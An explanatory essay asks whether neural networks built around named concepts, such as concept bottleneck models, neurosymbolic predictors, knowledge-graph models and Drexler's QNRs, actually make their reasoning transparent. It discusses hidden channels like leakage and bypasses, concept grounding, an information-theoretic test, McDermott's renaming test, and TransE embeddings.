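# Do explicit concepts make neural network reasoning transparent?

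## Neural networks with a layer or graph of named concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, but nobody chooses what the steps in between compute. Some researchers therefore build networks that must compute named properties of the input before answering. For example, a driving system might first determine whether the camera image contains a red light, a green light or a pedestrian, and then use those findings to decide whether to stop. Each of these is a *concept*, a property or thing that people have a name for and that the model uses as an intermediate step. The researchers hope that a person who can see the concepts can also see the reasoning.

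### Why an ordinary network is opaque

People call an ordinary neural network opaque, or a black box, because they can look at every number inside it and still not learn why it gave its answer. A driving network, for example, receives an image as a grid of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. A middle layer produces hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and the last layer outputs a probability of "stop".

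An *embedding* is a learned list of numbers that stands for an input, a word or a node inside a network. Embeddings are useful because a program can compare them. Some models learn embeddings for pictures and phrases together. To check a picture for a red light, the model multiplies each entry in the picture's embedding by the corresponding entry in the embedding of the phrase "red light", then adds up the products. A high total means a good match, although the individual entries still have no names.

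An entry can also serve more than one function. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons (the units that produce these numbers) as contributing to several features of a computation, in ways that vary with the context. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how an ordinary network tends to entangle concepts, so that nobody can trace how "red light" affects a given part of the embedding and, through it, the answer. The AI company Anthropic publishes its research on the insides of language models in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, whose front page states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its researchers long aimed for a full account of the mechanisms, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that they now put more weight on work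 likely to help safety within 18 months.

Cammarata dissents in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units have one main function. If that holds up, ordinary networks are much less opaque than the builders of concept models assume, and there is less reason to build concepts in by hand.

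### The concept bottleneck model

The simplest design puts a single layer of concepts between input and answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea and gave it its present name and form. The network has two parts. The *concept encoder*, g, maps the raw input x to one value per concept, and the *label predictor*, f, maps those values to the answer. The whole model is f(g(x)), and the concept layer is called a "bottleneck" because the input can affect the answer only through the concept values. In the driving example, x is a dashcam image, g(x) might be 0.9 for "red light", 0.1 for "green light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and f turns these three numbers into a decision.

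Training requires examples with three parts: an input x, the right answer y, and the right concept values c, usually marked by people. The training procedure then tries to make this sum small:

total loss = task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

The task loss grows when the answer is wrong, and the concept loss grows as the concept values move away from the annotations. The weight λ sets how much the concept loss contributes to the total. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and its three middle values need not correspond to named concepts.

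Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Joint training fits g and f together by minimizing the whole sum. Sequential training fits g to the concepts, then trains f on g's outputs. Independent training trains f on the true concept values, so f receives g's imperfect estimates only when the model is in use. Joint training gives g the most freedom to shift the concept values in ways that improve the answer.

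"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested this design on two tasks: grading arthritis from knee x-rays, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and identifying 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing color. The model trained on the concepts and the final answer together did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays (a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale) and slightly worse on the birds (19.9% wrong against 17.5%). In the bird model, the part that predicted the species from the concepts was a single layer of weighted sums, simple enough to write out. The part that predicted the concepts from the image was Inception-v3, a full-sized image network, so nearly all of the computation came before the named concepts.

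Because f receives only the concept values, a person can overwrite one of them and have the model recompute its answer. This is called an *intervention*. If the 0.9 for "red light" came from a lorry's brake lights, an operator can set it to 0, and f computes a new decision from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes only a value inside the model, so it tests the model, not what causes arthritis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) adds a second method, in which the user edits the raw input, for instance by painting the brake lights out of the picture, so that the encoder computes a different value.

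A concept's value can take several forms. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes hard models, where f receives only 0 or 1 for each concept, from soft models, where f receives a probability. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a more general notation, in which each concept may be an embedding of m numbers and a separate scoring function turns that embedding into the probability shown to the user. With m = 1, this is the original design. With a larger m, the user sees one number for "red light" while the label predictor uses all m numbers.

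### From a layer to a graph

In the basic design, the concepts are not linked, and Park points out that correcting one leaves the others unchanged. But if a traffic light's red lamp is on, the model should lower its estimate for the green one. A *concept graph* has concepts as nodes and the relations or influences between them as edges, so correcting one concept can change others. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) supports both interventions that alter only the answer and interventions that also alter linked concepts. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the edges run from causes to effects, and an intervention on one concept influences every node downstream of it.

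In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) give each node an embedding that represents the meaning of a concept and an activation, a single number for how strongly the image shows that concept. Each pair of concepts is joined by an edge with a learned weight, and the weights are the same for every image. In each round of message passing, the model computes a weighted sum of a node's own activation and its neighbors', then applies a non-linear function to get the node's new activation. The embeddings mix along the same edges. After three rounds, a small network computes the answer from the final activations.

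The number at the "red light" node already depends partly on the values at the "green light" and "pedestrian" nodes when the network uses it to compute the answer. Training sets the edge weights like any other weights in the network, so an edge between two concepts may reflect a real connection in traffic or merely an association that lowered the loss.

### The neurosymbolic predictor

A neurosymbolic predictor still uses a neural network to find the concepts, but it uses logic for the last step. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with the driving task used here, which they simplified from a set of dashcam images. Like g, a neural network outputs probabilities for "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian". An inference layer then applies a rule that people wrote in advance: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and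 otherwise go.

The network outputs probabilities, but the rule takes only true or false values. The probabilistic version therefore calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts that goes with it. Three yes-or-no concepts make eight combinations, and the car may go in just two of them, the ones with neither a red light nor a pedestrian. With the values above, and treating the concepts as independent, the probability of "go" is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If the operator sets "red light" to 0, the probability of "stop" falls to 0.2 and the car drives on. The value of "green light" never affects the result, because the rule does not contain it.

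Marconato and colleagues describe three other ways to combine a neural network with a rule. Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. During training, abductive learning works backwards from the right answer to find concept values that yield it under the rule and are close to the network's guess, then trains the network toward those values. The semantic loss penalizes the network during training for violating the rule. After training, the network computes its answer directly, without using the rule.

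Developers usually train all four on answers alone, since labeling the concepts in every image is expensive. When a network wrongly answers "stop", training can correct for the error, but no label identifies which images contain pedestrians. The rule determines how the "pedestrian" node affects the answer but puts surprisingly few limits on what the node responds to.

### Models with a knowledge graph

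A *knowledge graph* is a concept graph that stores facts in the form (entity, relation, entity). For example, ConceptNet, which covers everyday knowledge, includes (child, at location, classroom). Developers connect such graphs to language models because answering a question often requires facts that aren't in the question.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, set out the usual arrangement for multiple-choice questions. Take the question "What should a driver do at a red light?" and the candidate answer "stop". A text encoder turns question and candidate together into one embedding. The program also looks up the entities that occur in them, along with the edges that connect these, perhaps (red light, requires, stopping), and a graph encoder turns this small piece of the graph into a second embedding. A classifier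 takes both lists, joined end to end, and outputs a score:

score = classifier(text embedding, graph embedding)

The model scores each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. Some graph encoders use attention, which means the network computes weights for each question that determine how much each path through the graph contributes. Developers present the paths with the most weight as the explanation of the answer.

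The nodes here hold general knowledge, unlike those of the driving system, which hold findings about one scene. The text embedding reaches the classifier without passing through any node, so the model could in principle answer from the wording alone. Raman and colleagues altered the facts in the graph to test how much they matter, and the results made them doubt the explanations.

### Three senses of "transparent"

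Suppose the driving system stops and its display shows "red light 0.9". Calling the system transparent could mean that a person can *read* the intermediate values, so that she learns something true from the 0.9 about what the system found in the image. It could mean that she can *predict* from the three numbers that the car will stop. Or it could mean that she can *change* the answer by changing the values, as the operator did with the lorry.

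Other researchers draw similar distinctions under different names. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model "decomposable" if every part has an intuitive explanation, which is close to reading. His "simulatability" is stricter than predicting, because a person must be able to work through the whole calculation from the raw input in reasonable time. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) require that each concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, that the concept values determine the output, and that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the third sense "intervenability", which researchers measure by checking whether answers improve as people supply more of the correct concept values.

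A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Koh and colleagues describe a network that computes its concepts and its answer separately from the same input. The concepts may be accurate, and a person may predict the answer from them nearly every time, but overwriting them does not change the answer, because the answer never depended on them. The same is true of a semantic-loss model after training. Barbiero and colleagues mention a rule with a thousand conditions. Each condition may be clear and may affect the output, but no human can follow the whole rule. Lipton had concluded ten years earlier that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If the driving network has swapped "red light" and "pedestrian", which the rule treats alike, a person can still predict the stop and prevent it, even though the concepts describe the street incorrectly.

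### Where hidden computation could remain

Naming the nodes settles what the display looks like. The opaque part of the computation can carry on in four places.

The meaning of a node can be opaque. A designer named the node "red light", but the concept encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, determines what raises its value. The link between the node and what it stands for in the world is its *grounding*. As long as the answers are correct, a node with the wrong grounding looks just like a node with the right one.

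The value of a node can carry information that the node's name doesn't describe. A soft concept can take values between yes and no, so in a node for traffic lights, the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 could give the label predictor information about the scene that has nothing to do with traffic lights. Researchers call this *leakage*, and an embedding behind the node can hold far more of it than a single number can.

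The edges of a concept graph can also be opaque. The rule behind an arrow is written out in the neurosymbolic predictor, but in other models an arrow can stand for a great deal of arithmetic. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes earlier causal concept models that used neural networks to approximate the equations linking the nodes. The graph of such a model shows which concepts feed into "stop" but little about how they combine.

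Finally, there are *bypasses*, paths from input to answer that avoid the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes them as a second input to the label predictor, f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the output of the concept encoder and ψ(x) is any other representation of the input. The text embedding in a model with a knowledge graph is a bypass by design. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) keeps an unlabeled vector next to the readable concepts at each node and passes messages over both. Designers usually add a bypass because the concept set is incomplete. The driving system, for example, has no node for a barrier across the road, so it would drive into one if it relied only on its three concepts.

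## The case for named concepts and the objection that they only move the difficulty

Most people who argue for named concepts accept that some of the system's computation will remain opaque. They disagree with their critics about how much of the reasoning can be done with the concepts, and about whether the important part is what stays opaque.

### Drexler's graphs of embeddings

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) that AI systems should write down what they know in a language made for machines. He replaces each word of ordinary language with an embedding and the syntax with a graph, which gives a concept graph with an embedding at each node. He calls such structures quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, and discusses them in a 175-page report, *QNRs*.

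In the sentence "it was red, so she stopped", a reader has to look elsewhere to learn what "it" refers to. In a QNR, an edge would lead straight to the node for the traffic light, and the embedding there could record the lamp's exact shade and brightness. Drexler argues that this format can express everything natural language can and more, since an embedding can stand for any word and a graph can represent the structure of any sentence. In a later post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he illustrates this extra expressive power with face embeddings, which typically have on the order of 100 numbers and capture differences that would be very hard to put into words.

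Drexler wants AI systems to keep large shared stores of such graphs and look things up in them. Language models store facts in their weights, and he cites one that stores the first 824 digits of pi this way. He finds it implausible that a trillion adjustable weights are the best place for the 824th digit. He supports using external stores instead by citing a DeepMind system that retrieved passages from a huge collection of text and performed about as well as the language model GPT-3 with 1/25 as many parameters. Because that system retrieved ordinary text, it is evidence for external stores in general but little evidence for graphs of embeddings.

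Drexler's argument about transparency depends on the format being compositional, which means that people can work out the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts and how they connect. He expects that a network that has to store its knowledge as nodes and edges will tend to put one meaning in each node or small cluster of nodes, and that designers could strengthen this tendency during training. People could then inspect the stored knowledge piece by piece and edit it somewhat like a list of statements. Each correction would reach every system that consults the store.

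*QNR prospects* (2022), a review of Drexler's full report, adds an argument about how difficulty grows with size. In a model like GPT-3, the numbers that encode the digits of pi are mixed in with the numbers that encode philosophical ideas, so the reviewer expects the difficulty of finding one belief to grow roughly in proportion to everything the model knows. If the model were instead made of many small components, the difficulty of understanding any one of them should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a thousand concepts to a million would then make the search 1,000 times harder in a model like GPT-3, but at most twice as hard in one made of small components. The reviewer offers this as a guess and warns that the subject is at the limit of his understanding. The estimate also covers only one component at a time, so checking the whole store would still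 mean going through a million components.

Drexler allows that people may be able to read the graph only in part. In the best case, they could translate a piece of it into English with some loss. In other cases, they could at least explain in outline what the piece is about, perhaps with a diagram. In what he calls the worst plausible case, they could recognize the topic, such as stars as opposed to molecules, but the content of the representation would be "substantially opaque".

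That worst case deserves more weight than Drexler gives it, because his two main arguments are in tension. Embeddings are worth having because they can hold what words can't, but a translation into words will lose that content. The nodes of a QNR also come out of training, so nobody has named them in advance. And the edges may not show every relation. Drexler notes that pairs of embeddings can encode relationships, and that where a program can compute a connection from the embeddings, drawing it as an edge only saves computing time. A person who reads the edges would miss any relation that the system computes from the embeddings.

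Editing the store also doesn't always correct the network. Drexler mentions that a neural network can learn a store's contents through training and then use them without looking them up each time. It will then keep using the old contents after the store is corrected, until someone retrains it.

### Cyc as a dictionary for the network

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, would leave the network as it is and build a dictionary for it. In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, he expects future systems to learn their picture of the world as a giant unlabeled data structure. He imagines a tool that links the contents of that structure to items people can read. For the readable items, he suggests Cyc, a database of everyday knowledge, such as the fact that water will fall out of an upside-down cup. Its makers wrote it by hand over more than 35 years, with 1,000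 person-years of work.

English could also fill the readable side, and Byrnes thought a tool might use both. He saw two advantages in Cyc. An English word such as "light" has many senses, while Cyc, as he understands it, gives each sense its own entry. Cyc's millions of facts could also help check the links between its entries and patterns inside the network. If the tool has matched the entry for "screen door" with a pattern, for example, it can test whether the network encodes Cyc's fact that air can pass through a screen door. If many facts about screen doors fail this test, the match is probably wrong. All the evidence comes from the facts attached to the label, and Byrnes left open how a tool would find out whether the network encodes them.

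Readers of Byrnes's original Cyc post doubted that the database was worth buying. One said that nothing really useful had come of it, and another pointed out that researchers can now extract knowledge graphs from language models automatically. Byrnes welcomed that possibility but didn't see how an automatic method would produce unambiguous labels, such as one that distinguishes the Quaker sense of "friend" from the ordinary one. In January 2026 he marked the post as badly outdated in several respects and referred readers to a revised version.

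The proposal doesn't change the network, so it hides nothing new, but its coverage is limited. Byrnes expected a fuzzy match, with some entries corresponding to several patterns in the network and some patterns to several entries. He also expected some entries and some patterns to have no match. The network computes with all of its patterns, including those that match no entry.

### Logic as the language of explanation

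Researchers in neurosymbolic AI make the stronger claim that a system needs symbols before it can explain itself. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* states as an assumption that symbolic representation is "crucial" for systems that are explainable and aligned with human values. The paper also argues that the symbols should belong to formal logic. A chatbot already uses symbols, because it reads and writes words, but natural language is informal and ambiguous, so two people can read the same explanation differently. A logical formula has a fixed meaning, and a program can measure how well a network satisfies it.

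In this method, developers first train a network on data, then use logic tensor networks to connect some of its outputs and internal patterns to logical predicates. A user can query the network with a logical formula and get the formula's degree of truth as a score. One fairness query in the paper is whether the network gives the same outcome to any two people from different groups but in the same risk category. If the score is low, the user can turn the formula into a constraint, train the network further until the score improves, and then query it again.

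This kind of transparency is useful to someone with a definite question. But a high score on the fairness query shows only what the outcomes are like across the cases tested, not how the network arrived at them. The paper avoids logic at the level of pixels because such explanations, though precise, would be far too complicated to use. Instead, it offers first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") as a relevant approximation of what goes on inside the network. It also concedes that networks can learn concepts that satisfy the logic but differ from what people mean by them, and proposes to reduce that risk by letting users keep correcting the network.

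### "Conservation of computation"

The sharpest objection to Drexler's proposal came from a commenter on his post. The commenter argues that a system trained without constraints would probably represent the world in a loosely hierarchical way, with complicated functions connecting the pieces and side effects on the rest of the system, and that no simple graph would capture this. If the system is then forced to store its knowledge in simple graphs of pieces that people understand, and it can still do all the impressive things it did before, the commenter thinks the obvious inference is that the mysterious processing has moved, as "implicit knowledge", into whatever parts the designer left unconstrained.

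The commenter called this "conservation of computation" and attributed it to training, which is a search for whatever makes the system perform well. If a representation that people can't follow is useful, the search will tend to fit it in somewhere, even when a designer tries to keep it out. The more powerful the search, the less the designer's effort achieves. The commenter still thought the graphs could be a good rough picture of an AI system's knowledge, as long as nobody relied on them for detailed guarantees.

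Drexler replied that he didn't understand what "conservation of computation" meant, but he agreed that how designers distribute computation and storage affects where knowledge ends up. He disagreed with the picture of one agent and one all-powerful search, and expects many systems with different jobs instead. Skill at driving overlaps a little with skill at housecleaning but doesn't provide deep knowledge of quantum physics. Designers can therefore give each system enough capacity for its own task, but not orders of magnitude more, and keep general knowledge in a shared store that the system consults. Drexler accepts that the task systems may be opaque, but he thinks their local skills complement the readable store rather than replace it.

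The reply answers part of the objection. A driving network too small to contain a theory of human society would have to retrieve any such knowledge from a store that people can inspect. But this only helps if the size limit is tight, because a network large enough to drive well in traffic can also hold a good deal of other knowledge. Even with a tight limit, people could see what the car looked up and still not know why it braked. The store might contain the fact that a red light requires stopping, but the opaque network determines whether the light in the image is red, whether to consult the store, and what to do with the answer.

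The same objection has come up about training methods. The interpretability company Goodfire published a piece on using interpretability tools to shape what a network learns during training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, which discusses those plans, raises the worry that training against such a tool eventually ruins it, because the selection pressure moves to parts of the network that people don't know about or don't fully understand. This worry applies to concept bottleneck models because their concept loss rewards the network for making the displayed concepts look right.

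### Counting the information

The amount of computation needed to reach an answer depends on the method. A person can add up the numbers from 1 to 100 with 99 additions, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. A system that has to use named concepts might likewise find a simpler way to reach the same answers. However, restating the objection in terms of information makes part of it exact.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X be the input, Y the right answer and C the true values of the named concepts. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|C) is the number of bits X still adds about Y for someone who already knows C.

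Suppose somebody learns C first and then X. The rule for adding up information gives the total:

I(X,C;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)

If the input determines the concepts, as a clear photograph determines whether there is a red light in it, then knowing X and C together is no better than knowing X alone. The left side becomes I(X;Y), and so:

I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)

All the information the input contains about the answer is either in the named concepts or in the last term. An *incomplete concept set* has a last term greater than zero, which means the concepts leave out something needed to predict the answer. If the term is zero, the set is complete.

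Suppose a driving system must choose between braking hard, braking gently, holding its speed and speeding up. Each is the right choice equally often, so the right choice, Y, has 2 bits of uncertainty. The camera image, X, always determines Y, so I(X;Y) = 2. The system has one named concept, C, which is "obstacle ahead". When there is an obstacle, the right choice is one of the two kinds of braking, and when there isn't, it is holding speed or speeding up. The concept halves the options, so I(C;Y) = 1 and I(X;Y|C) = 1.

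Someone who knows only whether there is an obstacle must guess between two equally likely choices and will be right 50% of the time. If the system is right 100% of the time, it must be getting the second bit from somewhere other than the named concept. The bit might come through a bypass or through leakage, where the encoder gives 0.99 for an obstacle that calls for hard braking and 0.90 for one that calls for gentle braking. A person looking at the display would see "obstacle ahead" both times.

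A hidden channel that carries only about a fifth of a bit can raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. At 75%, the system chooses correctly between the two remaining options three times out of four. That leaves at most 0.81 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the hidden channel has to supply at least 0.19 bits.

This suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. If the model beats the best accuracy possible from the true concept values alone, some of its information came from elsewhere. In practice, researchers have to estimate that best accuracy by training a predictor on annotated concepts, and a weak predictor will underestimate it. A model can also score below the best accuracy and still use hidden information, for instance to make up for mistakes in its concepts.

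### Where the objection fails

The conclusion depends on the concepts being incomplete and on the constrained system doing as well as the unconstrained one, and either premise can be false.

Some narrow tasks have complete concept sets. If the simple stopping rule from the driving task is correct, "red light" and "pedestrian" determine the answer, and nothing else in the image can improve it. The right eight yes-or-no concepts can distinguish up to 256 classes, so 112 concepts were more than enough in number for the 200 species in Koh and colleagues' bird model, which was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. The small loss in accuracy is consistent with a nearly complete concept set but doesn't prove it, because the model learned its concepts and answers together, and its concept values could have carried extra information.

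Whether a set of concepts is complete depends on where the system is used, because the terms in the equation are averages over the situations the system meets. A driving system with no concept for barriers loses nothing on roads without them. When a crew puts a barrier across the road, the last term rises above zero, even though the model has not changed.

With a complete set of concepts, the network doesn't need a hidden path, but training may still produce one if it is easier to learn than the concepts.

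Whether the second premise holds depends partly on the designer, who can close every bypass, restrict each concept to yes or no, and accept the lower accuracy. In the example with the four speeds, the resulting car would make the right choice half the time, and nobody would want it. Where the missing information adds only a percentage point or two of accuracy, giving it up may be worthwhile, but experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

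Even where both premises hold, the accounting counts bits but ignores the work of computing them, which Drexler's critic cared about most. A single bit can take any amount of work to compute. Suppose a designer adds the concept "braking hard is right", and one like it for each of the other choices. The set is now complete because the concepts contain the answer, but displaying them doesn't explain how the model reached it. All the reasoning takes place in the concept encoder, before the first readable value. The bird model is a less extreme example.

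The equation can also give the same score to two very different systems. One might follow a long chain of readable rules and take only one bit, such as whether it is day or night, from an unlabeled measurement of brightness. The other might take one bit from readable concepts and one from a large opaque network. Showing that a bit came from outside the concepts therefore refutes the claim that the concepts account for the whole answer, but it doesn't show how much of the reasoning they do account for.

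In Drexler's graphs, C may well be complete if it includes the full embedding at every node, but only because the embeddings contain things that nobody has named. To learn how much a reader of the graph can know, we have to define C as what the reader can get out of the nodes.

### How hard to push

The objection becomes a practical problem when developers decide how strongly to favor readable structure. Researchers have argued about this for sparsity, a method that pushes most of a network's activity or connections to zero so that people have less to interpret. One participant said that a little sparsity leaves the network about as messy as before, while too much removes the flexibility that made it work. He estimated that useful levels of sparsity require 100 to 1,000 times more computing for the same training result. A researcher who had worked on one such method called that figure quite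 pessimistic, because his team had focused on getting the method to work and hadn't tried hard to make it efficient. He added that a readable model would still be very valuable to study even if it were far behind the best ones.

In a concept bottleneck model, the weight λ on the concept loss and the designer's decisions about bypasses and soft values determine how strictly the model must rely on its concepts. The equation shows that the accuracy lost through strictness depends on how complete the concepts are. If they are complete, even the strictest setting loses no accuracy in principle, although training may become harder. If they leave out half the information, as in the example with the four speeds, a lenient setting lets the second bit through by another route, while a strict one caps accuracy at 50%.

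The participant who described the dial saw one good solution, which is to build in structure that the subject matter really has. Such structure rules out wrong answers, so it can make a network both more readable and more capable. The dispute is then about who should draw the boundaries between concepts. According to *QNR prospects*, machine learning researchers tend to think that software divides up a task better than a researcher can, while Drexler implies that people have already done much of the dividing by choosing which things deserve a word.

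A developer who spent several months tuning a DNA language model for readability reported evidence on both sides. When he built in a real symmetry of DNA, that either strand can be read as the other in reverse, the network trained much faster. Many of its neurons also matched recognizable concepts. But he had hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known 22-letter patterns, and instead found a group of neurons that each responded to a single position within them. The network modeled the patterns well without having any single part that corresponded to either of the whole patterns biologists had named.

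## What gives a node its meaning: the label, the rules and the vector

The DNA model had learned two patterns, though no single part of it represented either one. Conversely, a designer can create a part and name it after a concept, but the part may do little of what its name suggests. A node in a concept graph has a name, connections to other nodes and often an embedding. Any of these might make it stand for red lights rather than brake lights.

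### Deleting the names

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized habits in his own field. Programmers at the time stored knowledge as networks of words, with entries such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott advised them to replace a suggestive name with a meaningless one, such as G1073, and see whether they still admired the program. He wrote that IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) "looks much more dubious" (quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Truly Part of You*, Read the Sequences). The program runs exactly as before because it only checks whether names match, so the reader supplied the psychological meaning of the original entry.

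McDermott judged whole procedures the same way. A blog note, *wishful mnemonics* (2023), repeats his example of a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott wrote that the researcher should instead call it G0034 and then try to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding. Yudkowsky's version is stricter because it replaces every name at once. A reader given only G1071(G1072, G1073) can't tell whether the entry is about happiness or hamburgers.

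John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the test to a type of model that many people consider transparent. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts from a textbook network in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make a sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The calculations use only the arrows and their probabilities. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, these affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects his productivity the next day. If the nodes were named with random strings, nobody could tell which of the two situations the network describes.

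Wentworth then compares a node named "tree" with an unnamed neuron. Researchers interpreting the neuron have to find out whether it responds reliably to trees rather than to anything green. They have to do the same work to check the node, ignoring its name. Wentworth concludes that models built from logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks. He adds that people may be lucky that neural networks pulled ahead, because no one is tempted to think they understand unlabeled parts.

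Unlike in his example, a node's name in a concept bottleneck model affects its weights during training, through the annotators. The concept loss trains the "red light" node to match annotations that people made with red lights in mind. Renaming the node G17 after training leaves every output the same. This training gives more reason to expect the node to respond to red lights than there would be for a neuron, but the evidence that it does is still its behavior on images, as it would be for a neuron.

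### How many parts there are, and who made them

Several readers thought Wentworth's title went too far. One compared how many unlabeled parameters a probabilistic model and a deep network need for the same task. If the probabilistic model needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, the network is clearly less interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. At one hour per parameter, working out 5 parameters takes less than a day of full-time work, 5,000 take two and a half years, and a trillion take 500 million years. The reader expected a probabilistic model with general intelligence to have billions of nodes and connections inferred from data, and so to be opaque too.

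Another reader argued that neural networks are hard to interpret because they are learned. A network can be readable if someone chooses each neuron's meaning in advance and sets the weights to match. On this view, people find logic and hand-drawn causal networks easier to interpret because a person designed them.

Hand design also makes mistakes easier to find. Whoever wrote the sprinkler network meant each probability as a claim about the world, so anyone who sees a 5% chance of a wet sidewalk after rain can tell it is wrong. Nobody can check a learned weight of 0.05 in the middle of a neural network this way, because by itself it doesn't describe anything in the world.

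A system's structure may help make its reasoning transparent even if its nodes have no names. One commenter argued that a system that applies a fixed inference procedure to a large network of probabilities has less room for dangerous computation than a neural network, which can compute almost anything. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running such a procedure internally, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't read the probabilities. With a system built that way, they would know the procedure from the start. Another participant partly accepted the argument but pointed out that the network of probabilities is itself a circuit, much like a neural network.

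The participants disagreed most about scale. A researcher in probabilistic programming cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator as symbolic models that are too complex for any one person to understand but still far more readable than a learned network. However, people wrote all three and named the parts as they went. A skeptic accepted that a program can learn a readable model of handwritten characters, because its designers limit it to building blocks that people understand. A learned model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated, and no one would have time to label its parts. A program could write the labels, but someone would then have to apply McDermott's test to each one.

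### What the connections settle

Yudkowsky takes an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which someone believes that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds. This person has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even false ones. If that is right, the facts around a node help determine what it stands for. Byrnes relied on this when he proposed checking labels against Cyc's facts.

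Suppose a graph contains only the facts (Ann, lives in, Leeds) and (Ben, lives in, Leeds). Swapping Ann and Ben gives the same two facts, so the graph doesn't distinguish them. In general, if names can be swapped without changing the list of facts, the connections can't show which node is which. More facts rule out more swaps, and here adding that Ben plays the guitar would be enough. But even a graph that allows no swaps may fit a second subject, as the sprinkler network fits sleep, so something outside the graph has to connect it to the world.

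In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network makes that connection. A participant in one debate about interpretability research argued that the symbols will mean what people intend only if they are attached to the right structures inside the network. Training a network to output "pedestrian" for certain images isn't enough, because training rewards the output and not the intended meaning. Splitting the system into modules doesn't help much either if nobody has established what the symbols passed between them mean. Researchers would therefore have to interpret the network before they could trust the logic built on top of it.

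His opponent agreed that good grounding matters but thought people could become confident of it in other ways. They might develop a theory of which training methods produce the intended meanings, test the system extensively, or combine these with inspecting the network's internals. The opponent also noted that a grounding can be correct before anyone has verified it. For the driving system, the two disagree about whether a long record of correctly handled street scenes could be enough evidence that "pedestrian" means pedestrian.

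### Turning a graph into vectors

Knowledge graphs are never complete, and developers use embeddings to predict the missing facts. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto, in *Modelling Symbolic Knowledge using Neural Representations*, describe the general method. Each entity gets a vector, and each relation gets a scoring function that rates how plausible it is that the relation holds between a head entity h and a tail entity t. In TransE, the model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, a relation is also a vector, r, and the score is:

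score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A fact gets the best possible score, 0, if the head vector plus the relation vector equals the tail vector. Suppose the vector for Cardiff is (1, 2), the vector for "capital of" is (3, 1) and the vector for Wales is (4, 3). The first two add up to the third, so (Cardiff, capital of, Wales) scores 0. If the vector for France is (7, 7), the sum is 5 away from it, so the false fact (Cardiff, capital of, France) scores −5.

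The vectors start as random numbers. Each training step takes a fact from the graph, makes a false one by replacing an entity, and adjusts the numbers so that the true fact scores higher. Training repeats this many times for every fact. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto warn that the results often depend heavily on details such as how developers choose the false facts.

The program identifies each entity by a number, so the word "Cardiff" is not used in the calculation. Cardiff's vector therefore depends only on the random starting values, the facts in the graph and the form of the scoring function.

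### Facts that the arithmetic adds

Marriage is a symmetric relation: if a is married to b, then b is married to a. For both facts to get a perfect score in TransE, two equations have to hold:

a + r = b

b + r = a

Adding the two equations gives a + b + 2r = a + b, so r = 0 and therefore a = b. The model can represent the marriage perfectly only by giving both spouses the same vector. It then gives a perfect score to the false claim that a is married to a. Any other fact about one spouse, such as a birthplace, also gets the same score for the other.

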